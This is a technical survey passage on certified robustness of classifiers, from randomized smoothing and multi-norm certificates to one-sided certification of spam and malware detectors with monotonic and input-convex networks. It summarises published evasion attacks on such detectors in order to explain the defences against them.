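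The difference is large. The table below compares the two kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 at the same standard deviation of 0.5, when 80% of noisy copies get the same label:

| Noise | ℓ1 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.42 | 1.94/255 |
| Uniform in a cube | 0.52 | 0.05/255 |

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) works out the best shape for each norm, meaning the one that, among shapes of equal volume, loses the least overlap under the worst small shift. This shape is a Wulff crystal, which physicists have studied since 1901 because it minimises the surface energy of a crystal. It is a cube for ℓ1 and a sphere for ℓ2. For ℓ∞ it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a very complicated polytope in thousands, but a sphere approximates it well.

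Their proof applies to inputs whose top class gets just over half the vote, but at equal standard deviations, Gaussian noise gives a larger ℓ1 radius than uniform noise once the top class has about 93% of the vote. Uniform noise still did better over whole test sets. At an ℓ1 radius of 1, it certified 59% of CIFAR-10 images and 49% of ImageNet images, compared with 39% and 40% for Laplace noise, the previous best. No distribution that Yang and colleagues tried beat Gaussian noise for ℓ2.

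Lipschitz networks use layers that preserve ℓ2 length, so they directly certify only ℓ2 robustness. The ℓ∞ radii implied by these certificates are much smaller. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 implies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.65/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09/255 on ImageNet.

Bound propagation works with intervals, and a set of intervals forms a box, which is the shape of an ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ2 ball of radius $\epsilon$ fits inside a box of half-width $\epsilon$, but the corners of that box are $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. For a neuron with equal weights on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the box gives an interval 55 times too wide. A verifier can fix this in the first layer by using the dual norm of the weights, but interval bounds on the next layer again describe a box. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that the competition for verifiers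 tested only ℓ∞ perturbations. They knew of no useful ℓ2 results from verifiers on adversarially trained networks of the size used in the competition.

### The dimension barrier for smoothing

After Gaussian smoothing succeeded for ℓ2 on ImageNet, many researchers hoped that a different kind of noise would do the same for ℓ∞. Yang and colleagues proved that standard smoothing certificates can't achieve this. Up to a constant factor, the largest radius they can certify is

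$$\min\!\left(1,\; d^{-(1/2 - 1/p)}\right).$$

The limit doesn't depend on the input dimension $d$ for $p \le 2$, but it shrinks as $d$ grows for $p > 2$. Under ℓ∞ it is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 1/55 on CIFAR-10 and 1/388 on ImageNet. Gaussian noise matches this rate for every $p$, so better noise can improve only the constant factor.

The theorem assumes that smoothing is useful in two ways:

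- **Robustness.** If a base classifier gives a class somewhat more than half the vote at $x$, the class keeps at least half at every point within the certified radius. This has to hold for every possible base classifier, because the certificate uses only the vote share.
- **Accuracy.** For any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier has clearly different vote shares at the two points. Otherwise the noise has erased the difference between them.

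These requirements conflict under ℓ∞ because small changes to many pixels can together be as detectable as a large change to one. Two images that differ in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so the noise has to leave that difference detectable. Changing all $d$ pixels by $1/\sqrt{d}$ gives a perturbation of the same ℓ2 length, so under Gaussian noise it is exactly as detectable, and some base classifier could use it to change the vote. The full theorem shows that no other noise avoids the problem, even if its distribution varies with the input.

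Yang and colleagues call the accuracy condition very mild, but it seems stricter than that for ℓ∞. An image classifier doesn't need to distinguish two photographs that differ in one pixel, and noise strong enough to hide that difference might leave the object recognisable. In their experiments, however, smoothing remained useful up to ℓ1 radii of the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so ImageNet's larger images didn't allow much larger radii.

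The barrier doesn't apply to other methods. For example, networks trained with interval bounds certify about 35% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The barrier also doesn't rule out certificates that use more than the vote share. Yang and colleagues cite one such method, by Dvijotham and colleagues, but it is about 100 times slower. The theorem covers two classes, so a certificate that used information from more classes might avoid the barrier too. Existing certificates compare only the top two, so it still applies to them.

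Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the fault lies with the certificates, not with smoothing itself. If the noise is uniform inside a ball and the base classifier gives the same answer almost everywhere, the smoothed prediction never changes. But a certificate based on the vote share must account for the possibility that every point outside the original ball belongs to another class. Shifting the ball by 5% of its radius leaves 97% of it overlapping with the original in two dimensions but only about 17% in 3,072 dimensions, so the certificate fails there.

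Their remedy is to query the base classifier with several kinds of noise when computing the certificate. They use the extra noise only to gather information, so the smoothed classifier and its clean accuracy stay the same. They prove that enough kinds of noise bring the certified radius as close as desired to the true one. However, the number of kinds their proof requires grows exponentially with the dimension, although prior knowledge about the classifier can reduce it.

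The usual certificates can probably be improved. Ettedgui and colleagues slightly increased the radius of the noise for three CIFAR-10 networks. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the correct class then received a larger share of the vote, which can't happen where the usual certificate is exact. This shows that many certificates are too small, but it doesn't show by how much.

### Noise that differs between pixels

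Smoothing usually adds equally strong noise to every pixel. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) vary the strength so that pixels the classifier depends on can receive less noise. They use "asymmetric" to describe the noise, while Pfrommer and colleagues use it to mean certifying only one class.

Let $\sigma_i$ be the factor by which the method scales the noise on pixel $i$, and let $R$ be the radius that the usual formula gives for unscaled noise at the observed vote share. The certificate then covers every perturbation with

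$$\left\|\left(\frac{\delta_1}{\sigma_1}, \dots, \frac{\delta_d}{\sigma_d}\right)\right\|_p \le R.$$

With $R = 1$ and two pixels scaled by 0.5 and 2, an attacker may change the first pixel alone by up to 0.5 or the second alone by up to 2. The largest ordinary ball inside this region has a radius of only 0.5, because the smaller factor limits it. Hong and colleagues report certified accuracies up to 182.6% higher than earlier methods at large radii. This is a relative gain, so an accuracy of 10% would become about 28%.

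The method takes an existing certificate in some norm and stretches it, so it doesn't remove the dependence on dimension. The ℓ∞ radius for Gaussian noise still has $\sqrt{d}$ in the denominator. One formula that Hong and colleagues list does look like an exception. For noise with a density proportional to $e^{-\|z\|_\infty/\lambda}$, the ℓ∞ radius is

$$\lambda \ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)},$$

with no $d$ in sight. The dimension is hidden in $\lambda$. In $d$ dimensions, this noise has a standard deviation of about $0.58\,d\lambda$ per pixel, so keeping the noise at a fixed strength means making $\lambda$ smaller as $d$ grows. On CIFAR-10 with a vote share of 80%, the resulting radius is about 29 times smaller than the Gaussian one at the same standard deviation.

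### Combining two smoothed classifiers

A simple way to cover two norms is to smooth the classifier twice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) certifies each image once with Gaussian noise and once with uniform noise. If both smoothed classifiers give the same label, the combined classifier keeps the larger radius in each norm. If one abstains, it uses the other's result, and if the labels differ, it abstains.

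On CIFAR-10, this raised the average ℓ1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783, counting misclassified images as zero. The average ℓ2 radius stayed at 0.742, and clean accuracy rose from 59.3% to 60.3%. The ℓ1 gain of about 6% is modest, given that the method needs a second full round of sampling. The chance of a false certificate can also double, because either sample could be unrepresentative.

The larger radius is a weaker guarantee than usual. Within it, the combined classifier can't return a different label, but it might abstain, even with exact vote shares. Suppose the uniform classifier has an ℓ1 radius of 1 and the Gaussian one has 0.8. An attacker's change of size 0.9 can't alter the uniform classifier's label but might alter the Gaussian one's, and the combined classifier would then abstain.

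### Certificates for every norm at once

Two certificates together can prove more than either does alone. Suppose a classifier keeps its prediction throughout an ℓ1 ball of radius $\epsilon_1$ and an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\epsilon_\infty$, and neither ball contains the other. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, calculate the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the two combined:

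$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}.$$

In high dimensions this is hardly better than converting the ℓ1 radius. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon_1 = 2$ and $\epsilon_\infty = 2/255$, it gives 0.037, compared with 0.036 from conversion.

A linear classifier allows a much stronger conclusion. Its inputs with a given label lie on one side of a flat boundary. If two points are on that side, so is every point on the line between them. The prediction is therefore constant not only in the two balls but also in their convex hull, the region obtained by filling in all such lines. When $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$ is a whole number, the largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull has a radius of exactly

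$$\sqrt{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty},$$

and a similar formula covers other ratios and every other norm. The dimension has disappeared. For the CIFAR-10 values above, the radius is 0.125, more than three times as large as before.

The two-dimensional toy spam filter has an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.286. The union of the balls with these radii guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.357, while their convex hull guarantees 0.4, which is the filter's exact ℓ2 radius.

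A ReLU network is linear only within regions where no neuron switches between active and inactive. Croce and Hein therefore train it so that the edges of the region around each training image, as well as the decision boundary, are far away in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The formula then gives a radius for every norm in between. (The feature-convex networks of Pfrommer and colleagues also have a formula for every norm, without needing linear regions.)

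Croce and Hein ran separate verifiers for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on 1,000 test images and counted an image only if it had all three certificates. On CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, their network certified 35.4% of images. None of the ten other training schemes they tried certified more than 2%, although several were designed for certification in a single norm. Their network's accuracy under attack was 36.2%, so the certificates were nearly exact. A network adversarially trained on all three norms kept 42.9% accuracy under the same attacks but had no certificates. Its accuracy on clean images was 64.6%, compared with 53.0% for Croce and Hein's network.

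### Training for several norms

Larger limits make the conflict between norms more obvious. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) trained seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks and certified them at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and an ℓ1 limit of 1. Their framework, CURE, extends SABR's small-box training to several norms.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
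|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Sum of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 losses | 51.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
| Larger of the two losses | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| Larger loss, with two additions | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| Fine-tuned from an ℓ∞ network | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

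The first two rows are unsurprising given the norm inequalities. A certificate at 8/255 in ℓ∞ implies an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, far short of 0.5, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 implies an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. The zero means only that the verifier proved nothing at 8/255.

The first addition in the fifth row, bound alignment, encourages similar margins under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, but only on images already certified by interval bounds. It is meant to stop training in one norm from undoing progress in the other. The second addition compares each certified training update with an ordinary one, layer by layer, and mixes in the ordinary update where the two point in similar directions. Alignment raised accuracy in all three norms from 16.8% to 23.6%, and the second addition raised it to 26.3%.

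Fine-tuning starts from a finished ℓ∞ network and takes a fifth as many passes through the data as training from scratch. It has the highest combined accuracy across all three norms, but its clean accuracy is more than nine points below that of the fifth row. According to the abstract, CURE improves this combined accuracy "to" 25.8% on CIFAR-10, but 25.8 is the gain in percentage points, from 3.5% to 29.3%.

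Most of the loss comes from covering ℓ∞. The network in the fifth row loses only about two points of clean accuracy and two points of ℓ∞ accuracy compared with the ℓ∞ network, so adding the other norms makes little difference. But it loses 29 points of clean accuracy and half of the ℓ2 certificates compared with the ℓ2 network. A user who only expects ℓ2 attacks would do much better with the ℓ2 network.

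The additions don't always help. On Tiny ImageNet, where the limits were smaller, simply training half of each batch for ℓ2 and half for ℓ∞ gave 23.5% in all three norms, compared with 22.4% for the version with both additions. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that their ℓ2 training encloses the ball in a box, which loosens the bounds, and that tools for ℓ1 certification are less mature.

### Rotations and other changes outside ℓp balls

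Certificates that covered every ℓp norm would still leave out many changes that people barely notice. Brightening every value in an ImageNet photograph by a tenth of its range is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞ norm and about 39 in ℓ2 norm, both far beyond any radius discussed so far. *TSS*, a 2021 paper by Li, Weber and colleagues, reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

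These changes have large norms but few parameters. A rotation has one, the angle, so TSS certifies a range of parameters instead of a ball of images. If $\phi(x, a)$ is the image $x$ after a change with parameter $a$, the certificate proves that

$$f(\phi(x, a)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ in the range}.$$

Brightness is an easy case because adding $a$ to every pixel and then adding $b$ is the same as adding $a + b$. The classifier can therefore take the most common label over copies with random brightness, and the smoothing theorem applies to one number instead of thousands of pixels. If the random brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2 and 99% of copies get the same label, the prediction is safe for brightness changes of up to 0.47, regardless of image size. Li and colleagues call changes that combine in this way resolvable. Contrast, blur and shifts by whole pixels also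 qualify, although the best distribution for the random changes varies. For blur, it is exponential.

Rotation is harder because the pixels of a rotated image don't line up with the original grid, so software has to interpolate between them. Rotating by 10 degrees and then by 5 therefore gives a slightly different image from rotating by 15. TSS samples many angles, computes an upper bound on the interpolation error between them, and certifies the prediction against that error as well. This gave a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

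A certificate for rotation does not cover pixel noise or an unanticipated kind of change, so TSS replaces one restricted threat model with another. Jiang and colleagues found that a network trained for geometric changes was not robust across the ℓp norms.

### Is ℓp certification still worthwhile?

Mangal and colleagues describe two objections to ℓp threat models. Critics say the models are too weak because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small in any norm. Critics also say the models are too strong because they let an attacker adjust every input value freely, which requires complete control over the input.

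Mangal and colleagues defend ℓp certification as a minimum requirement for systems where security matters, because a classifier whose answer flips after an imperceptible change to its input is hard to trust with larger changes. They also argue that a certificate needs a precise definition of which inputs count as similar, and nobody has one for similarity in general. A second neural network could check whether two images show the same thing, but an attacker might fool it along with the classifier.

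This is a good argument against waiting for a certificate that covers everything people consider the same. It isn't a reason to prefer ℓp balls to other precise sets, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees, which TSS can also certify.

Mangal and colleagues' other main argument is that ℓp robustness is a foundation for other kinds. Methods developed for ℓp balls carry over when researchers bound the parameters of a transformation, as TSS does with smoothing. They also cite evidence that ℓp training improves robustness to other changes. Jiang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 support this only in part. Across three sets of geometric changes, the ℓ∞ network had an average certified accuracy of 28.1%, and training on the sum of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 losses raised it to 34.9%. The ℓ2 network had the highest certified accuracy on rotations of up to 10 degrees, 36.6%, but had no certificates for the other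 two sets, which included shearing and scaling. Neither single-norm network had any certificates against an attacker who could replace a 2 × 2 pixel patch, while the best multi-norm network had a certified accuracy of 16.0%.

The restriction to one norm matters less when the operator knows what attackers can do. For example, an ℓ1 certificate suits a malware detector that reads bytes, and an ℓ∞ certificate would add little because the attacker can change a byte completely. Attacks on image classifiers rarely have such a natural limit, so a certificate in one norm covers fewer of the plausible attacks.

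## Certifying only the class an attacker wants to escape

A phishing attacker wants the spam filter to pass phishing emails as ordinary mail, and gains nothing when the filter flags an ordinary message. Conventional certification covers both mistakes, which Pfrommer calls "unnecessarily broad" here. His other examples include malware, fake news, social media bots, fraudulent insurance claims, financial fraud and phishing websites. In each, a classifier chooses between two classes and attackers want to avoid only one, the sensitive class. Asymmetric certification proves robustness for inputs that the classifier puts in the sensitive class, and requires only good clean accuracy on the rest.

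Certifying only the spam class lets designers use classifiers whose scores are easy to bound from below but hard to bound from above, such as the feature-convex networks that Pfrommer and colleagues propose. The proof for any single spam message is no easier, because it still has to show that no small change can push the message's score below the threshold.

### The formal problem

Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's score and let $\tau$ be a number that the operator chooses. The classifier flags $x$, meaning that it assigns $x$ to the sensitive class, when

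$$g(x) + \tau > 0.$$

A certificate of radius $r$ for a flagged input proves that $g(x+\delta) + \tau > 0$ for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| < r$. Inputs that the classifier doesn't flag get no certificate.

Pfrommer and colleagues describe performance with two quantities. The first, $\Gamma(r, \tau)$, is the share of sensitive test inputs that the classifier flags with a certified radius of at least $r$. At $r = 0$, this is the clean accuracy on the sensitive class, $\alpha_1(\tau)$. The second, $\alpha_2(\tau)$, is the clean accuracy on the other class.

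The toy spam filter's weights have an ℓ2 norm of 5, so a flagged message has an ℓ2 radius of $(g(x)+\tau)/5$. Suppose the test set contains four spam messages with scores of 4, 2, 1 and −1, and four ordinary messages with scores of 0.5, −0.5, −2 and −3.

| τ | Spam flagged, $\alpha_1$ | Spam certified at radius 0.3, $\Gamma(0.3, \tau)$ | Ordinary mail passed, $\alpha_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 25% | 100% |
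| 0 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The filter's weights are the same in every row. At $\tau = 4$ it flags every message in the test set, and its certified accuracy on spam is perfect. As $\tau$ grows further, every radius grows too, and the filter approaches one that labels every message "spam" and has infinite radii. Standard certified accuracy would penalise its mistakes on ordinary mail, but $\Gamma$ counts only spam, so $\Gamma$ means little without $\alpha_2$.

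Pfrommer and colleagues therefore plot $\Gamma$ as a surface, with the radius on one axis and the difference $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ on the other. They compare it to the ROC curve, the standard plot of correct detections against false alarms. The surface takes little computation for the toy filter because $\tau$ is added to the score, so one calculation per message gives its radius at every $\tau$. For randomised smoothing, no simple formula describes how moving the base classifier's threshold changes the votes, so each value of $\tau$ requires new samples.

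The methods are compared at $\tau^*$, the value of $\tau$ at which the two clean accuracies are equal, which is 0 in the table. Raising $\tau$ can only increase $\alpha_1$ and decrease $\alpha_2$, so this point is easy to find. For classifiers with explicit scores, it can be read off the ROC curve. Smoothing requires a binary search that reruns the predictions on the test set until the two accuracies differ by less than 1%.

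Balancing the accuracies makes the comparison fair, but few operators would run a filter this way. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) uses a dataset of Android apps with about nine harmless apps for every malicious one. With both accuracies at 90%, a detector checking 1,000 such apps would flag 90 malicious ones and 90 harmless ones, so half of its alarms would be false. An operator who wants fewer false alarms has to lower $\tau$, which shrinks every certified radius. In the table, passing all the ordinary mail leaves only a quarter of the spam certified. Certified accuracies at $\tau^*$ are therefore likely to be higher than a deployed filter would achieve.

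### Good-word attacks

Spam and malware researchers studied one-sided attackers long before anyone framed the problem in terms of certified radii. In 2005, Lowd and Meek described the good-word attack, which appends legitimate-looking words to spam. The spammers they considered had no access to the filter, so they had to guess which words would work or send test messages to find out.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how well the attack works when the spammer knows the filter's weights. They trained logistic regressions on two public email collections, using as input which of the 10,000 most common words each message contained. Appending the words with the most negative weights got every spam message through. This took seven words on the 2006 collection and four on the 2007 one.

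The same trick works on software, because a program usually still runs if someone adds data it never uses. Fleshman and colleagues appended an unused section to malicious Windows files and filled it with bytes chosen by a gradient attack. This evaded MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, on 95.4% of files. Another detector, which looks for particular six-byte sequences, missed every file once the attacker added the 41 most harmless-looking sequences. Herzog and colleagues report that Liang and colleagues also evaded a deployed system, the phishing-page classifier then used in Chrome, by adding harmless-looking features to pages.

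### Non-negative and monotonic classifiers

Good words work because they have negative weights. If training forbids negative weights, nothing the spammer adds can lower the score. For a linear filter with $w_i \ge 0$ for every $i$, an addition is a perturbation with $\delta_i \ge 0$ for every $i$, so

$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) + \sum_i w_i\delta_i \ge g(x).$$

The constant $b$ has to be negative, or the filter would flag everything. The filter then labels a message ordinary unless it has enough suspicious content. Suppose we change the toy filter's weights from $(3, -4)$ to $(3, 0)$ and set $b = -3$. The message $(2, 1)$ now has a score of 3, and the spammer can add any number of ordinary words without changing that score.

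The same argument applies to any monotonic classifier, meaning one whose score never falls when an input value rises. A neural network is monotonic if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease, such as ReLU, because raising a layer's inputs then never lowers its outputs. Training can keep the weights non-negative by setting any negative weight to zero after every update.

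This guarantee has no radius. It covers additions of any size, including an appended section larger than the original file. The drawback is that the classifier can't use evidence that an input is harmless, and Fleshman and colleagues' results show what this costs:

| Classifier | Evasion rate: ordinary | Evasion rate: non-negative | Clean accuracy: ordinary | Clean accuracy: non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
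| MalConv | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Six-byte sequences | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam filter, 2006 | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam filter, 2007 | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

The 2006 result is worse than it looks, because a filter that labeled every one of those emails as spam would be right 66% of the time. For malware, most of the loss comes from missed detections. Without any attack, MalConv missed 2.8% of malicious files, while its non-negative version missed 11.2%.

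Whether this is a good trade depends on how much spam uses the attack. On the 2006 collection, the ordinary filter caught 99.3% of unmodified spam and none of the attacked spam, while the non-negative one caught 82.0% of both. The non-negative filter therefore catches more spam overall if more than about 17% of spam contains well-chosen good words. On the 2007 collection, the break-even point is about 6%.

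Researchers have tried to reduce the loss in accuracy. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, started from strictly non-negative weights and then tried softer limits, which give up the full guarantee. Herzog and colleagues keep the guarantee but change how the detector represents an app. Their detector, MalSets, works as follows:

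1. Extract the app's features as text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls.
2. Convert each string into a list of numbers with a text encoder and a small neural network.
3. For each position in the list, keep the largest number that any string produced.
4. Add up these maxima using non-negative weights.

If the largest number at some position is 5, adding a harmless string that produces 3 leaves it at 5. Adding strings can't lower any maximum, so the score can't fall. The small network in the second step can have negative weights, because it processes each string separately and an added string can't change the result for an existing one. The text encoder also handles strings that never occurred in training, whereas many detectors ignore them. In the Android dataset, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period were new.

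Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on 30 months of apps, with attackers who could graft up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps onto each malicious one. None of the five attack strategies evaded it, as the proof implies. More importantly, they claim that MalSets matches the best detectors when nobody is attacking, whereas an earlier monotonic detector lost about 13% of its detection rate.

### Additions that remove something

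The guarantee depends on what counts as an addition. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) note that an attacker edits a program, while the detector uses only features computed from it. They prove that a monotonic detector is safe if none of the attacker's edits can lower any feature. If the attacker can only add strings, the number of readable strings meets this condition, but the share of characters in those strings that are "e" doesn't, because adding strings without that letter lowers it.

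MalConv's non-negative version failed on 0.6% of files for a similar reason. The network pads every file to a fixed length with a special value. Malicious files in the training data were smaller on average and so had more padding, which the network learned to score as slightly malicious. Appending a section to a file replaced some of the padding and lowered the score. Fleshman and colleagues suggest making the network ignore the padding value. The problem may be larger than they found, since *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites three later studies in which appended content still fooled the non-negative MalConv.

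Better features sometimes restore the guarantee. For example, an attacker who replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent function lowers the count for CreateFile but not the combined count for both functions. Gimenez and colleagues prove that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features. This result doesn't help anyone find good features, because the processed feature can be the detector's own output.

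Monotonicity gives no guarantee against attackers who remove or replace content. With the non-negative toy filter, a spammer who halves the frequency of the suspicious word in $(2, 1)$ lowers the score to 0 and gets through. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes a practical case where scripts that secretly mine cryptocurrency avoid detection by using another name for a hash function. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compared monotonic classifiers with networks trained to resist both insertions and deletions. The monotonic classifiers had higher verified accuracy against insertions, but those networks were more robust to unrestricted attacks.

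Pfrommer and colleagues address this weakness by combining the one-sided goal with a norm. Their certificates cover additions, deletions and replacements, but only up to a limited size.

### When the one-sided assumption fails

Fleshman and colleagues rightly argue that the author of a harmless program has no reason to want it flagged. A rival might want it flagged, however. A competitor could post scam-like comments on a shop's website so that a phishing filter blocks the page, or edit a shared article so that a fake-news classifier suppresses it. The attacker needs some way to alter the victim's content, which is common on social media but much rarer for software.

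Asymmetric certificates offer no protection here, and enlarging them can make things worse. In the toy filter, raising $\tau$ by 1 adds 0.2 to the ℓ2 radius of every flagged message and moves every ordinary message 0.2 closer to being flagged. If the classifier is monotonic, the owner also can't offset a rival's suspicious content by adding harmless content, and has to find and remove what the rival added.

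For classifiers with more than two classes, Pfrommer and colleagues suggest a two-stage system, in which a certified classifier separates malware from clean files and any other classifier then names the type of malware. On Malimg, with 24 types of malware, the system reached an overall accuracy of 96.5%. The certificates cover only the first stage, so an attacker might still disguise one type of malware as another. Licences generally prevent researchers from distributing clean files, so the test used one type of malware in their place. The result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms on real programs.

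Two stages are enough when attackers want to reach only one class. A traffic-sign classifier has no such class, since one attacker may want a car to miss a stop sign and another may want it to brake for a sign that isn't there. Non-negative weights also don't transfer well to problems with several classes, because the prediction depends on the differences between scores. If adding a feature raises the correct class's score by 1 and another class's by 5, the correct class's lead over that class falls by 4, even though both weights are positive. Fleshman and colleagues replaced the softmax output with a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, but they acknowledge that strong attacks such as PGD still defeat the resulting model.

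The last difficulty concerns the norm. An image attacker usually has to keep changes small so that people don't notice them, but nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program. As Gimenez and colleagues point out, the program only has to keep working. A small edit can also be very large in the chosen norm. In Malimg, inserting one byte near the start of a file shifts almost everything after it and can change most of the 262,144 pixels. Malware authors also use packing, which compresses or encrypts the whole program and unpacks it when it runs. Neither a realistic ℓ1 radius nor monotonicity covers packing. Fleshman and colleagues leave packed files to dynamic analysis, which means running a program in a controlled environment and watching what it does.

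### Certificates in a deployed filter

Asymmetric certificates are available only for messages on which the attacker didn't succeed. If a spammer alters a message and the filter passes it, the filter has put it in the ordinary class, so it gets no certificate. If the filter flags the message, the certificate shows how much further the spammer would have to change it to get past the filter.

The discarded certificates are the ones an operator needs when deciding whether to trust a message in the inbox. In the toy filter at $\tau = 0$, a message with a score of −2 is 0.4 from the boundary in ℓ2, so a spammer limited to smaller changes can't have moved it across. A message with a score of −0.5 is only 0.1 from the boundary, and the operator can't rule out an attack. An asymmetric method certifies neither message. Two-sided certificates may therefore be useful to the operator even though they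 cover more than the attacker's goal requires.

Even a two-sided certificate wouldn't prove that the message is harmless. Cullen and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude that the only reliable signal certification currently gives an operator is a missing certificate, which might justify a closer look. Asymmetric certification loses this signal too, because every message the filter passes lacks a certificate.

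Asymmetric certificates are more useful before deployment. If $\Gamma(r, \tau)$ is 80% on a test set, at least 80% of the spam messages in that set can't escape through any change smaller than $r$, whatever method the spammer uses. This helps an operator choose between filters without knowing whether any particular message has been altered. Applying the result to future spam assumes that those messages resemble the test set before they are altered, but spammers can also write entirely new messages.

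Cullen and colleagues worry that people will read more into a "guarantee" than this and neglect other security measures. They agree that certificates can improve security, but think a false sense of safety is likely to undo the benefit. They offer no measurements to support this prediction about how people behave, but their advice is sound either way. They want certificates to be one part of a wider process that includes fixed rules and human review. They also want researchers to explain what a radius means for a given dataset, because a radius of 2 could contain no other real inputs in one dataset and nearly all of them in another.

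They also recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Their earlier paper, *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), showed that attacks that use certificates often find smaller successful changes than comparable attacks that don't, so publishing radii can reduce security. The proofs still hold, because the successful changes all lie outside the certified radius of the original input. Keeping the radii private is easy for a spam filter, since senders don't need to see them.

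## Feature-convex networks and their certificates

Asymmetric certification needs a score that is easy to bound from below. A convex function never drops below any of its tangent planes, so its value and gradient at one point bound it from below everywhere. Feature-convex networks, which Pfrommer and colleagues proposed along with the asymmetric problem, turn this bound into a certificate. They apply a fixed feature map $\varphi$ to the input and then an input-convex neural network (ICNN) $g$, which produces the score. The classifier flags $x$ when $g(\varphi(x)) > 0$.

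### A network with a convex output

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph:

$$g(\theta u + (1-\theta)v) \;\le\; \theta\, g(u) + (1-\theta)\, g(v) \quad \text{for } 0 \le \theta \le 1.$$

Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced ICNNs in 2017. For an input $u$, the network computes

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_1 u + b_1), \qquad z_l = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_l z_{l-1} + C_l u + b_l), \qquad g(u) = A_L z_{L-1} + C_L u + b_L.$$

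The weights between hidden layers and into the output, $A_2, \dots, A_L$, must be non-negative. The first-layer weights $A_1$, the weights $C_l$ on direct connections from the input, and the constants $b_l$ can have any sign.

The output is convex for these reasons:

1. Each neuron in the first layer returns the larger of zero and a linear function, which is convex.
2. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and it stays convex after adding the linear term $C_l u + b_l$.
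3. ReLU is convex and never decreases, so applying it to a convex function gives another convex function.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to the output. A single negative weight can break the argument. For example, two neurons can compute $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which is convex. If the next layer gives both neurons a weight of −1 and adds a bias of 1, it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - |x|)$, a tent-shaped function that peaks at zero and isn't convex.

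Monotonic classifiers need non-negative weights in every layer, whereas an ICNN's first layer can have negative weights. A spam filter built as an ICNN can therefore treat ordinary words as evidence that a message is harmless, but it lacks the monotonic classifier's guarantee against additions of unlimited size.

### The feature map

Without a feature map, the inputs that the classifier doesn't flag always form a convex set. If $g$ is at most zero at two points, it is at most zero everywhere between them. Suppose a filter looks at a single number, ordinary messages have the values −2 and 2, and spam has the value 0. Convexity requires

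$$g(0) \le \tfrac12 g(-2) + \tfrac12 g(2),$$

so any ICNN that passes both ordinary messages must also pass the spam. Swapping the classes removes the problem, because the ordinary messages would then lie between the spam messages.

For colour photographs, Pfrommer and colleagues use the map

$$\varphi(x) = (x - \mu,\; |x - \mu|),$$

where $\mu$ is the average value of each colour channel in the dataset and the absolute value applies to each entry separately. In the one-number example with $\mu = 0$, the features are $x$ and $|x|$. The score $1 - |x|$ is linear in these features, so an ICNN can compute it, and it flags the spam and passes both ordinary messages. As a function of $x$, it isn't convex.

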